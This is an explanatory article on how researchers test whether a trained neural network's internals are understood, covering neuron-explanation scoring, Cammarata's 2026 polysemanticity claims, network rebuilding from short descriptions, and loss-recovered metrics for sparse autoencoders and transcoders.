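# Tests of whether a trained neural network has been understood

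## What it means to claim that a trained network is understood

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and only a little on instructions that a programmer wrote. It takes an input such as an image or a sentence, in numerical form, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. Each resulting number is the *activation* of one unit, often called a neuron, on that input. A training algorithm sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the right answers, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that error, called the *loss*. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as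 a search, among all networks with the same architecture, for the one whose predictions deviate least on average from the correct labels.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out what computation it performs. The result is an explanation of how the network produces its behaviour, given in words, code, equations or a simpler model.

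It may seem strange that anyone needs such a thing, since nothing in a network is hidden. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value, and they locate the difficulty in complexity rather than opacity. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any input. Yet VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that the people who build the most advanced systems admit they do not fully understand them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described the same gap for networks that classify images or play Go: they had a complete description of the computation, and beyond pointing at the weights they could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. (They thought the short code that trains a network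 much easier to understand than the network that comes out.)

Gao and Ganguli (2015) discuss what it means to understand a circuit in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, which is mainly about the brain. They would be reluctant to say that anyone understood a circuit if simulating it in full detail were the only way to predict its behaviour. Their benchmark comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that a person understands a set of equations if they can say something about the solutions without solving them. For example, physicists can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without computing the flow numerically each time.

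A researcher's feeling of understanding a network is a poor substitute for a test. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that it is easy to find stories in complicated systems, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who thinks the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

### The parts of an explanation

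Most explanations in this field are built from features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, usually as a single neuron or as a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many neurons' activations). A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes circuits as parts of a model that turn one set of features into new ones. In an image classifier, for example, detectors for wheels and windows may feed a detector for cars. Researchers test whether a component matters by *ablation*, which means replacing its contribution with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and checking how the output changes.

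Single neurons are often poor units for explaining a network, because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this polysemanticity and suggest superposition as a possible cause. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, so each neuron contributes to many features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with no more features than neurons could also have polysemantic neurons, if the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

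Researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, hoping that each entry will correspond to one feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already committed to the theory that features are linear directions and that few are active at once.

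Superposition itself is in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best evidence for it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his main example was a famous neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that both share. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought several examples were still polysemantic. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper had yet to appear.

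### Perfect matches that explain nothing

Suppose a network takes a string of ten brackets, each opening or closing, and always correctly labels it "balanced" or "unbalanced". A string is balanced if every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening one and no opening bracket is left over.

One explanation of this network is a record of every multiplication and addition it performs on an input string to produce the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a trace the straightforward explanation. They point out that it is a formal proof, since the trace of *f*(*x*) proves that *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *f* is the network, *x* the input and *y* the output. The trace is accurate and complete, but it doesn't help a reader predict the output for another string without running the network again. Gao and Ganguli would not call that understanding. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theories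 of deep learning when they note that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world.

For every input, a network has a trace, the full record of its computation. The trace is as accurate as an explanation can be, so it would pass any test that required only accuracy. Every network would then count as understood as soon as its training ended, and "understood" would no longer distinguish some networks from others. A test of understanding must therefore require more than accuracy.

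A lookup table has the same defect. A table with 1,024 rows completely reproduces the network's behaviour on strings of ten brackets, but strings of twenty brackets would need 1,048,576 rows, while the rule about pairing stays one sentence long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of a humanly understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs. A lookup table fails this condition. Lillicrap and Kording use tic-tac-toe to show how much shorter a description can sometimes be. The game can be played in 255,168 ways, but three rules are enough to never lose.

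Networks sometimes memorise answers, and a table of those answers may be the truest available description of the mechanism for the memorised part. A test that penalises length will still mark that description down. This seems right to the extent that the test is meant to measure how much a person can grasp, and wrong if it is meant to measure only whether the description is true.

Penalising length does less to rule out a second opaque network as an explanation. Researchers can train a small network to copy the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the copy may be accurate and much shorter than the original. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that the compressed versions were in no meaningful sense understandable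 to a human. Lindsay records a corresponding complaint from neuroscience, where critics say that neural-network models of the brain replace one black box with another. The copy lets someone predict the original's outputs without running the original, but only by running the copy. To exclude such a copy, a test must also require either that a person can reason with the explanation or that its inner steps correspond to those of the original network.

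### Same outputs, different mechanism

The bracket network could produce the same outputs by different algorithms. One algorithm reads a string from left to right and keeps a running depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. Another algorithm repeatedly deletes adjacent matching pairs until none are left, and the string is balanced if nothing remains. Both give the same answer on all 1,024 strings, so nobody could tell from outputs alone which one the network uses, or whether it uses some third method. To find out, an investigator would have to look inside the network, perhaps for an activation that tracks the depth, and then alter that activation to see whether the output changes accordingly.

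Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can succeed. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness*, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations there. Many papers use "faithfulness" without specifying which kind, so readers need to check what each paper compared.

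*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two research groups, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, analysed the same algorithmic task and produced what looked like two valid explanations of the same model. The proposed mechanisms contradicted each other, so at least one explanation must have been wrong somewhere, and any checks the groups had run did not settle where.

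The usual way to classify such descriptions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers the representation and the sequence of steps, and the *implementation* level covers how the steps happen physically. For the bracket network, "it decides whether the brackets balance" is a computational description, the running depth and the deletion of pairs are rival algorithmic descriptions, and the trace belongs to the implementation level.

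Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers already know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level, and mostly want to know the algorithm. Lindsay thinks neuroscientists want to know roughly the same thing about the brain. However, different tests give evidence about different levels. Passing a test that compares only outputs supports a claim about what the network computes, but very little about how. Interventions on activations can test claims about the algorithm. Proofs and estimates that start from the weights are firmly grounded in the implementation, but a proof can be valid without containing anything a person would recognise as an algorithm.

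### Four things to fix before testing

The sentence "we understand this network" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the behaviour, the input distribution, the tolerated error and the baseline.

The *behaviour* is what the explanation is supposed to account for. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an explanation of its top choice may leave the other probabilities unexplained. The bracket network might label one string "balanced" with 51% confidence and another with 99%, and a rule that gives only the label would miss the difference. Explaining one neuron also doesn't explain the network. Nanda's worry about Cammarata's results, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is partly about this: a neuron with an innocent meaning could serve a quite different purpose in combination with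 others.

The *input distribution* states which inputs the test uses and how often each kind occurs. Suppose a researcher proposes that the bracket network simply counts, and outputs "balanced" whenever the string contains as many opening brackets as closing ones. The explanation is false, since a string that begins with a closing bracket can pass the count. Whether a test exposes it depends entirely on the strings:

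| Test strings | Agreement between counting rule and network | Agreement if one always gives the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half balanced, half balanced strings with one bracket flipped | 100% | 50% |
| Random arrangements of five opening and five closing brackets | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| All 1,024 strings, equally often | 79.5% | 95.9% |

Flipping one bracket in a balanced string always makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal, so the false rule makes no errors on the strings in the top row. Only 42 of the 252 arrangements in the middle row are balanced, but the rule classifies all 252 as balanced. If the pass mark is 95% agreement, the same explanation of the same network passes on the top row and fails on the middle row. The strings in the top row are roughly what one would get by adding a typing error to correct examples, which is a natural way to build a test set.

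*Tolerated error* covers both how much disagreement to allow and how to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision, and they add that the metric is also a choice. A rule that fails on one input in a thousand may be good enough for steering a model, but useless for guaranteeing that the model never does a particular thing. Changing the standard can greatly change the verdict. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. Better tools presumably explain some of the rise, but IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. If he is right, part of the rise comes from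 the definition.

The last blank is the *baseline*, the score that somebody with no understanding would get. In the table's bottom row, the counting rule agrees with the network on 79.5% of strings, which is worse than the 95.9% that always answering "unbalanced" would score. Some measures have a baseline built in. *Loss recovered*, for example, sets an ablated network at zero and the original at one, so its value depends on how badly the ablation damaged the network.

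The most direct test is to give a written explanation to a person or a language model and see how well they can predict the network's behaviour from it. Researchers can also replace part of the network with a simpler model and measure how much the loss increases. To test a circuit, they leave it intact, disturb the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour survives. They can also use the explanation to change the network, after stating which outputs should change and which should not. A more laborious test is to write equivalent weights by hand from the explanation, as Rabiza describes researchers at OpenAI doing for a circuit that detects curves. Language models may do some of this work, by producing weights from a description or a description from weights. Description length counts the bits needed to state the explanation and whatever it fails to capture. Proof length measures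 how much the explanation shortens a proof that the network performs at least to a given standard, compared with trying every input. A mechanistic estimate derives the network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. Researchers can then compare the estimate, and the computation it required, with those from sampling.

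## Predicting behaviour from a written explanation

Someone who has never looked inside a network should be able to use a good explanation of it. To test this, one party studies the network and writes an explanation. A second party receives only that text and some new inputs, and predicts either the network's output or the activation of one particular unit for each input. The tester then compares the predictions with what the network did. Researchers call a model *simulatable* to the extent that a person can make such predictions.

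The score depends on the reader as well as on the text. Given the explanation "it decides whether the brackets balance", any competent reader would get all 1,024 of the bracket network's labels right. A reader who had no explanation, but knew the network's task and that it never makes a mistake, would do equally well. The explanation therefore added nothing, despite the perfect score. The baseline for this test should be the score of an equally capable reader who gets only the inputs and a statement of the task.

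### Human readers

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers of science De Regt and Dieks (2005) hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Their criterion is close to Feynman's benchmark, but De Regt and Dieks add that intelligibility depends on the context, including the scientists' skills, so the same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

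By this criterion, it is better to ask how a network's behaviour would change than to ask for exact numbers. A reader who knows that the bracket network keeps a running count of depth can immediately predict that moving a closing bracket to the front of a balanced string will flip the label, because the depth drops below zero at the first step.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed tests of this kind. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations from five methods. Only two of the methods clearly helped, each in a limited setting.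 People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, which is a good reason to test readers instead of relying on their ratings.

### Language models as writers and readers

Human readers are too slow to run this test on a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's strongest language model, both to write the explanations and to predict activations from them, for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first received passages on which a neuron fired strongly, with the activation marked on each token, and wrote a short explanation. A separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the explanation and a set of passages, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token.

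The score is the correlation between the estimated and the true activations, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and is close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the simulator can score well without matching whether a strong activation for this neuron is 2 or 200. The squared score is the share of the variance in the true activations that the estimates account for after the best linear rescaling, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variance.

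Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about one in 300, and describes most of these as not very interesting. Human-written explanations were better than GPT-4's. The researchers raised scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its explanations, by using more capable models as explainers, and by training the subject network with a different activation function. The last method changes the network being studied, not just the explanation.

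A score may be low because the explanation is wrong, because the simulator is too weak to use it, or because no short explanation exists. OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for.

High scores are ambiguous too, because they depend heavily on which passages are used. For example, a neuron might fire at full strength on the names of months and not at all on anything else. An explainer given passages full of months might write "words about time". The simulator would then predict full activation on every word about time, including "hour" and "yesterday". In the invented figures below, the passages on which the neuron fires most contain many months and few other words about time, while random passages have the opposite mix.

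| Passages | Months | Other words about time | Remaining words | Score of "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating, 100 words | 20 | 2 | 78 | 0.94 |
| Random, 100 words | 1 | 9 | 90 | 0.30 |
| Both together, 200 words | 21 | 11 | 168 | 0.78 |

The explanation "names of months" would score 1 in every row. The vague explanation scores almost as well on top-activating passages, but on random passages nine of the ten activations that the simulator predicts from it do not occur. Pooling the passages gives 0.78, which looks respectable only because nearly all the months are in the top-activating half.

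Bills and colleagues pooled top-activating and random passages by default. On that mixture, 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total) scored above 0.7. When they scored the same explanations on random passages only, the number fell to 732, or about 0.2%. The mixture is useful because a neuron that fires once in 10,000 words may not fire at all in a handful of random passages, which would leave no variation in its activity to correlate with the predictions. But the smaller number is more relevant to what neurons do on ordinary text.

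In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations on the strict reading that a neuron that stands for a concept should fire on all the strings that refer to the concept and on no others. They built strings to check for both missed and false activations, and found high error rates even among the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the most confidence. They also altered the neurons' activations and found little or no sign that the network used the neurons in the way the explanations implied. Predicting activations from an explanation can't detect this second problem, because a neuron may fire on exactly the strings that refer to months even if nothing later in the network depends on it.

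Labels for combinations of neurons turned out to be vague too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature researchers found in a small model that seemed to represent God. On closer inspection, the "God" feature might also fire on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God.

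More recently, researchers have trained models to write the explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to describe their own features, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model trained to explain its own features did so better than a different model trained to explain them, even when the other model was more capable. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Such training makes descriptions easy to produce, but a model can learn the mistakes of the methods that supplied its training answers, so its descriptions still need testing on new inputs.

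### From 1.7% to 90%

In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to the question of how many neurons have a short explanation. He had started the 2023 project at OpenAI, and he now gives much higher figures for GPT-2 XL, the network that project studied, and for Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger language model with public weights. He calls his audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary.

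| Figure | Network | Units counted | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's estimates, made from a short text, correlated above 0.7 with the true activations |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has just one main meaning, in Cammarata's assessment with AI tools |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | "Neuron poles" | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

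The sample of 500 is large enough for a useful estimate. If 70% of a random sample of that size qualify, the true share is probably between 66% and 74%. But the 2023 figure counts successful predictions, while the 2026 figures count judgements about meaning. The imaginary months neuron has exactly one meaning, yet if GPT-4 had labelled it "nouns", the simulator would have predicted so many false activations that the score would probably have fallen below 0.7, even on the pooled passages. A neuron with a label that poor would count towards the 70% but not the 1.7%, so the figure could rise without any change in the neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures do not measure the same thing.

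The Qwen figure also uses a different unit, the pole. A pole is apparently one side of a neuron's range, with inputs that push the neuron up in one pole and inputs that push it down in the other. A neuron with one meaning in each direction would then count as two clean poles, whereas a count of whole neurons might have recorded it as one mixed neuron. Cammarata classes about another 7% of poles as having two related jobs, and 2% to 4% as not yet understood.

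The definition also allows a neuron to respond to inputs related to its main one. IBTimes UK describes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern, in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training, recursive generalisation. Under the 2023 procedure, a simulator given an explanation that mentioned only the letters "iy" would fail to predict the response to "do it yourself" and would score lower. In the audit, such a neuron can still count as having one main job.

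Neel Nanda's complaint that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely is largely about cases like this. He told readers that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The usual definition of polysemanticity leaves a lot to judgement, since two people can easily disagree about which concepts are unrelated. Cammarata's essay partly answers this by arguing that a neuron often seems polysemantic because the observer has not yet found the right explanation. He also argues that a neuron with two or three grouped meanings should count as having one meaning, because those meanings are similar within the network.

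Some striking cases support his view. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Base64 strings (a way of encoding data as apparently random letters and digits) and some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. Someone who stopped before doing this would have seen an arbitrary mixture and recorded the neuron as polysemantic.

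However, a broad enough concept can unify almost anything. "Words about time" unifies months and hours, and "things with edges" would unify most photographs. An overly broad explanation scores lower in a test on random inputs, because a reader using it predicts activations that do not occur. So the dispute between Nanda and Cammarata can be partly tested, one neuron at a time.

The test could be applied to the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata explains by a pointed shape. Hindustan Times lists some of the evidence: the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A reader told only "cats and cars" would be unlikely to predict the pool tables. A fair test would give each explanation to a separate reader who had not seen the neuron's activations, and have both predict its response to random photographs. "Pointed shape" would not necessarily predict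 better overall. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. If so, an explanation that mentions cats, cars and the shape may predict better than one that mentions only the shape.

To compare current tools with those of 2023, researchers could write new explanations for the same 500 sampled neurons and score them by the old procedure on random passages. Also scoring the old explanations with a current simulator would show how much of any gain came from better explanations and how much from a better simulator.

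### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

A reader who can predict each neuron separately may still be unable to predict the behaviour of the whole network. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of whole networks. A language-model agent had written the weights of these networks directly in code, without any training. For each of 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 read the code of the best network it had produced and described it in at most 200 words. A fresh session of the same model received only that description and the task, and built a new network. The researchers did this twice per task. The new network's outputs serve as the reader's predictions of what the original will do.

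Thirteen of the tasks have exact answers. They include adding two numbers, sorting digits, and putting dates into a standard format. Every original network and every rebuilt one got all 2,000 unseen test examples right. These scores provide no evidence about the descriptions, because a control session that received the task but no description also scored 100% on all thirteen.

The rebuilt networks and the controls did differ in size. The geometric mean over the thirteen tasks was 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals for the rebuilt networks, and 2,043 times as many for the controls. The descriptions evidently conveyed something about a compact design, but a parameter count is weak evidence about the algorithm. One of the networks that the agent wrote finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (*A*, *B*) with (|*A* − *B*|, min(*A*, *B*)). From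 84 and 36 it goes to 48 and 36, then 12 and 36, 24 and 12, 12 and 12, 0 and 12, and finally 12 and 0, which gives the answer 12. A network that tried possible divisors one at a time would also output 12, and might be about as small. To tell them apart, one would check whether the rebuilt network holds 48 and 36 after the first step. Mehta and colleagues compared outputs, errors and sizes, but not intermediate values.

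The 200-word limit was also generous for networks this small. The smallest fully accurate networks that Opus 5.5 wrote for these tasks had a median of 166 parameters, so 200 words would nearly be enough to list the weights. The rebuilt networks differ in size from the originals, which suggests that Opus didn't do this.

The other four tasks involve ordinary language: sorting questions into six types, judging whether a film review is positive, spotting paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The original networks make mistakes on these tasks, so a reader has to predict their errors as well as their right answers. The rebuilt networks were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average. Their errors correlated with the originals' errors at 0.74, against 0.51 for the controls, which were built without any description (95% interval for the difference, 0.18 to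 0.26). The descriptions therefore explain only part of the 0.74. The controls' correlation is presumably high because some sentences are hard for any simple set of rules.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure on these tasks too, because a control mispredicts the original network whenever it gets right an answer that the original gets wrong. For the question-sorting task, some controls were rule lists with 207 million parameters and could score higher than the original.

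The sentiment network has 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that flips positive evidence when it comes after a word like "not". A 200-word description can't list all the patterns, so the rebuilding session has to supply most of them from its own knowledge of English. The description can state the flipping rule in one sentence, though, and a reader who knows the rule can make the kind of qualitative prediction De Regt and Dieks had in mind. For example, the reader would expect the network to have trouble with "not only funny but moving", where the praise follows a "not" that doesn't negate it.

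Mehta and colleagues repeated the test on networks that predict brain activity, where the agent could not rely on a complete textbook algorithm. One network, an 865-line program, computes features of photographs. The researchers fit a linear model to predict recorded responses in the visual cortex from those features. The predictions had a correlation of 0.488 with the recordings, compared with 0.451 for networks rebuilt from a 185-word summary.

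In a similar model, for people listening to stories, the correlation rose from 0.067 to 0.104 in one round of revision. The researchers read the new features and found that they encoded only a word's position in the story. The features were tracking a signal at the start and end of each brain scan that had nothing to do with language. Fresh sessions also reproduced these features from a written description. The explanation let people see that the gain was not progress on language, which they could not have seen from the accuracy score alone.

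These results don't show that trained networks can be described in 200 words. A short description was likely to exist here because the agent had instructions to prefer structure that a person could understand, a second agent audited its edits for interpretability, and on the exact tasks it mostly implemented algorithms it already knew. Opus also wrote its descriptions from the code that set the weights, which a trained network doesn't have. The same language model did both the describing and the rebuilding, so a phrase like "subtractive Euclidean algorithm" could replace a page of instructions, but a trained network may use a method that has no name. Mehta and colleagues note that their approach relies on the agent's explanations staying faithful to the weights, and that stronger agents will need continued checks for opaque heuristics.

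The procedure would carry over to a trained network with a few changes. Researchers would write the description from weights and activations, and compare the rebuilt network with the original on inputs the original gets wrong. If the original makes no errors on its task, they could give both networks inputs from outside the task. For example, a network tested only on three-digit numbers will still produce an output for "12,(7=", and a reader can't guess that output by working out the correct answer.

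## Replacing parts of the network and measuring the loss recovered

Mehta and colleagues could rebuild whole networks from short descriptions because an agent had designed those networks to be readable. With a large trained language model, researchers usually start by replacing one part with a more interpretable model. They leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure how much worse the modified network predicts text.

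Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's numbers separately.

The replacement is usually a sparse autoencoder or a *transcoder*. To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers have it reconstruct the activations at one point in the network and pass the reconstruction to the next layer. The autoencoder only describes the activations, leaving the original layers to do all the computing, whereas a transcoder replaces a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to produce an MLP's outputs from its inputs, using a wider layer in which only a few units are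 active at a time. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

### The formula and its baseline

For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure it on the same text with the original network, with the replacement, and with the part ablated. Then:

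loss recovered = (ablated loss − replaced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The percentage of loss recovered depends on which ablation is used as the baseline, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which one was chosen. Suppose the original network has a loss of 3.0 and the replacement raises it to 3.2. If setting the layer's output to zero gives a loss of 8.0, the replacement recovers 4.8 of the 5.0 increase, or 96%. If setting the output to its average gives a loss of only 4.0, the same replacement recovers 0.8 of 1.0, or 80%. Zeroing can do more damage because the later layers were not trained on a block of zeros and may produce nonsense. The average is closer to the inputs they were trained on, and using it removes only what the layer contributed about this particular text.

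Papers also differ in how they report the result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe their score as the rise in loss from the replacement divided by the rise from zeroing. Taken literally, that would give 4% in the example, and lower scores would be better. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) gives the raw rise in loss, about 0.0035 for a transcoder that replaces one MLP in GPT-2. This avoids having to choose an ablation, but a reader can't judge the figure without knowing how much the loss would rise if the MLP were removed. If it rose by 0.3, the transcoder would have recovered 99% of that, but if it rose by 0.01, only 65%.

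The loss can also stay the same while the network's predictions change. Suppose the next word is "cat", and the original network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%. A patched network that gives "cat" 60% and "car" 30% has the same loss on that word. So some researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two networks' full probability distributions and is zero only if the distributions are identical.

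The score also depends on how many dictionary entries may be active at once. Researchers can usually raise it by allowing more entries, which improves the reconstruction but lengthens the explanation of each token. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty on active entries, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no kink in the curve to suggest a natural stopping point.

### Measuring the gap in training compute

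In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues objected to zero ablation as a baseline. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the loss becomes very high and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase. Their autoencoder, which had 16 million dictionary entries and was trained on GPT-4's residual stream at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, recovered 98.2% by this measure.

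"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" instead reports how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the patched network's loss. To estimate this, one trains models of increasing size by the same recipe, plots their loss against training compute, and finds where the curve reaches the patched network's loss. For GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, the estimate was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

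Both figures can be right because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. Even a small model learns common words and basic grammar, which closes most of the gap between nonsense and a good model. After that, each small improvement requires several times more compute. In the invented example, suppose that a tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 0.2:

| Loss with replacement | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation | Equivalent training compute |
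|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (no damage) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 96% | 80% | 10% |
| 3.4 | 92% | 60% | 1% |
| 3.6 | 88% | 40% | 0.1% |

A fall from 96% to 92% looks minor, but here it corresponds to a model trained with a tenth as much compute.

The compute scale also has problems. A patched network with the same loss as a smaller model may not have the same abilities, since it might make slightly worse predictions everywhere instead of failing at the hardest ones. Outsiders rarely have the series of comparable models needed to draw the curve. The 10% figure describes one autoencoder at one layer of a model OpenAI released in 2023, so it is a poor guide to what newer dictionaries can do.

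Neither scale detects a replacement that is accurate but has no useful structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with an entry for every possible activation could reconstruct activations perfectly using one active entry per token. It would be a lookup table that recovers 100% of the loss with the greatest possible sparsity. Real dictionaries are finite, but 16 million entries is already a lot to read. Loss recovered does not account for dictionary size, whereas a measure based on description length would.

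### Anthropic's replacement model

Replacing one layer shows little about how the layers work together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced every MLP in a language model at once. They did this for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

The researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and is active only if that input exceeds a threshold. An active feature contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For example, layer 5's MLP output is reconstructed by summing the contributions of active features in layers 1 to 5. Training minimises the reconstruction error across all layers plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88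 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

To run the full replacement model, researchers substitute the reconstructions for all the MLP outputs and let attention run as usual. Errors accumulate because an imperfect reconstruction in layer 1 changes the input to the layer 2 features, and the transcoder was trained only on activations from the unmodified network. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different. A 50% match rate is far above chance with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but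 a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining any particular answer.

To study one prompt in detail, Ameisen and colleagues built a *local replacement model*. They ran the original network on the prompt, recorded the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and added these differences to the reconstructions as constants, called error nodes. If an MLP's true output in some direction is 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the error node adds the missing 2. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the same correction.

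The local model also reuses the attention patterns recorded from the original run. An attention pattern is a set of weights for how much each token draws from each earlier token. The local model also reuses the numbers the network used to rescale activations. With these fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Researchers can draw this as an *attribution graph*, with an arrow for each contribution, and remove the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

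The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those to features that promote "DAG". This looks like a sensible account of how to finish an acronym.

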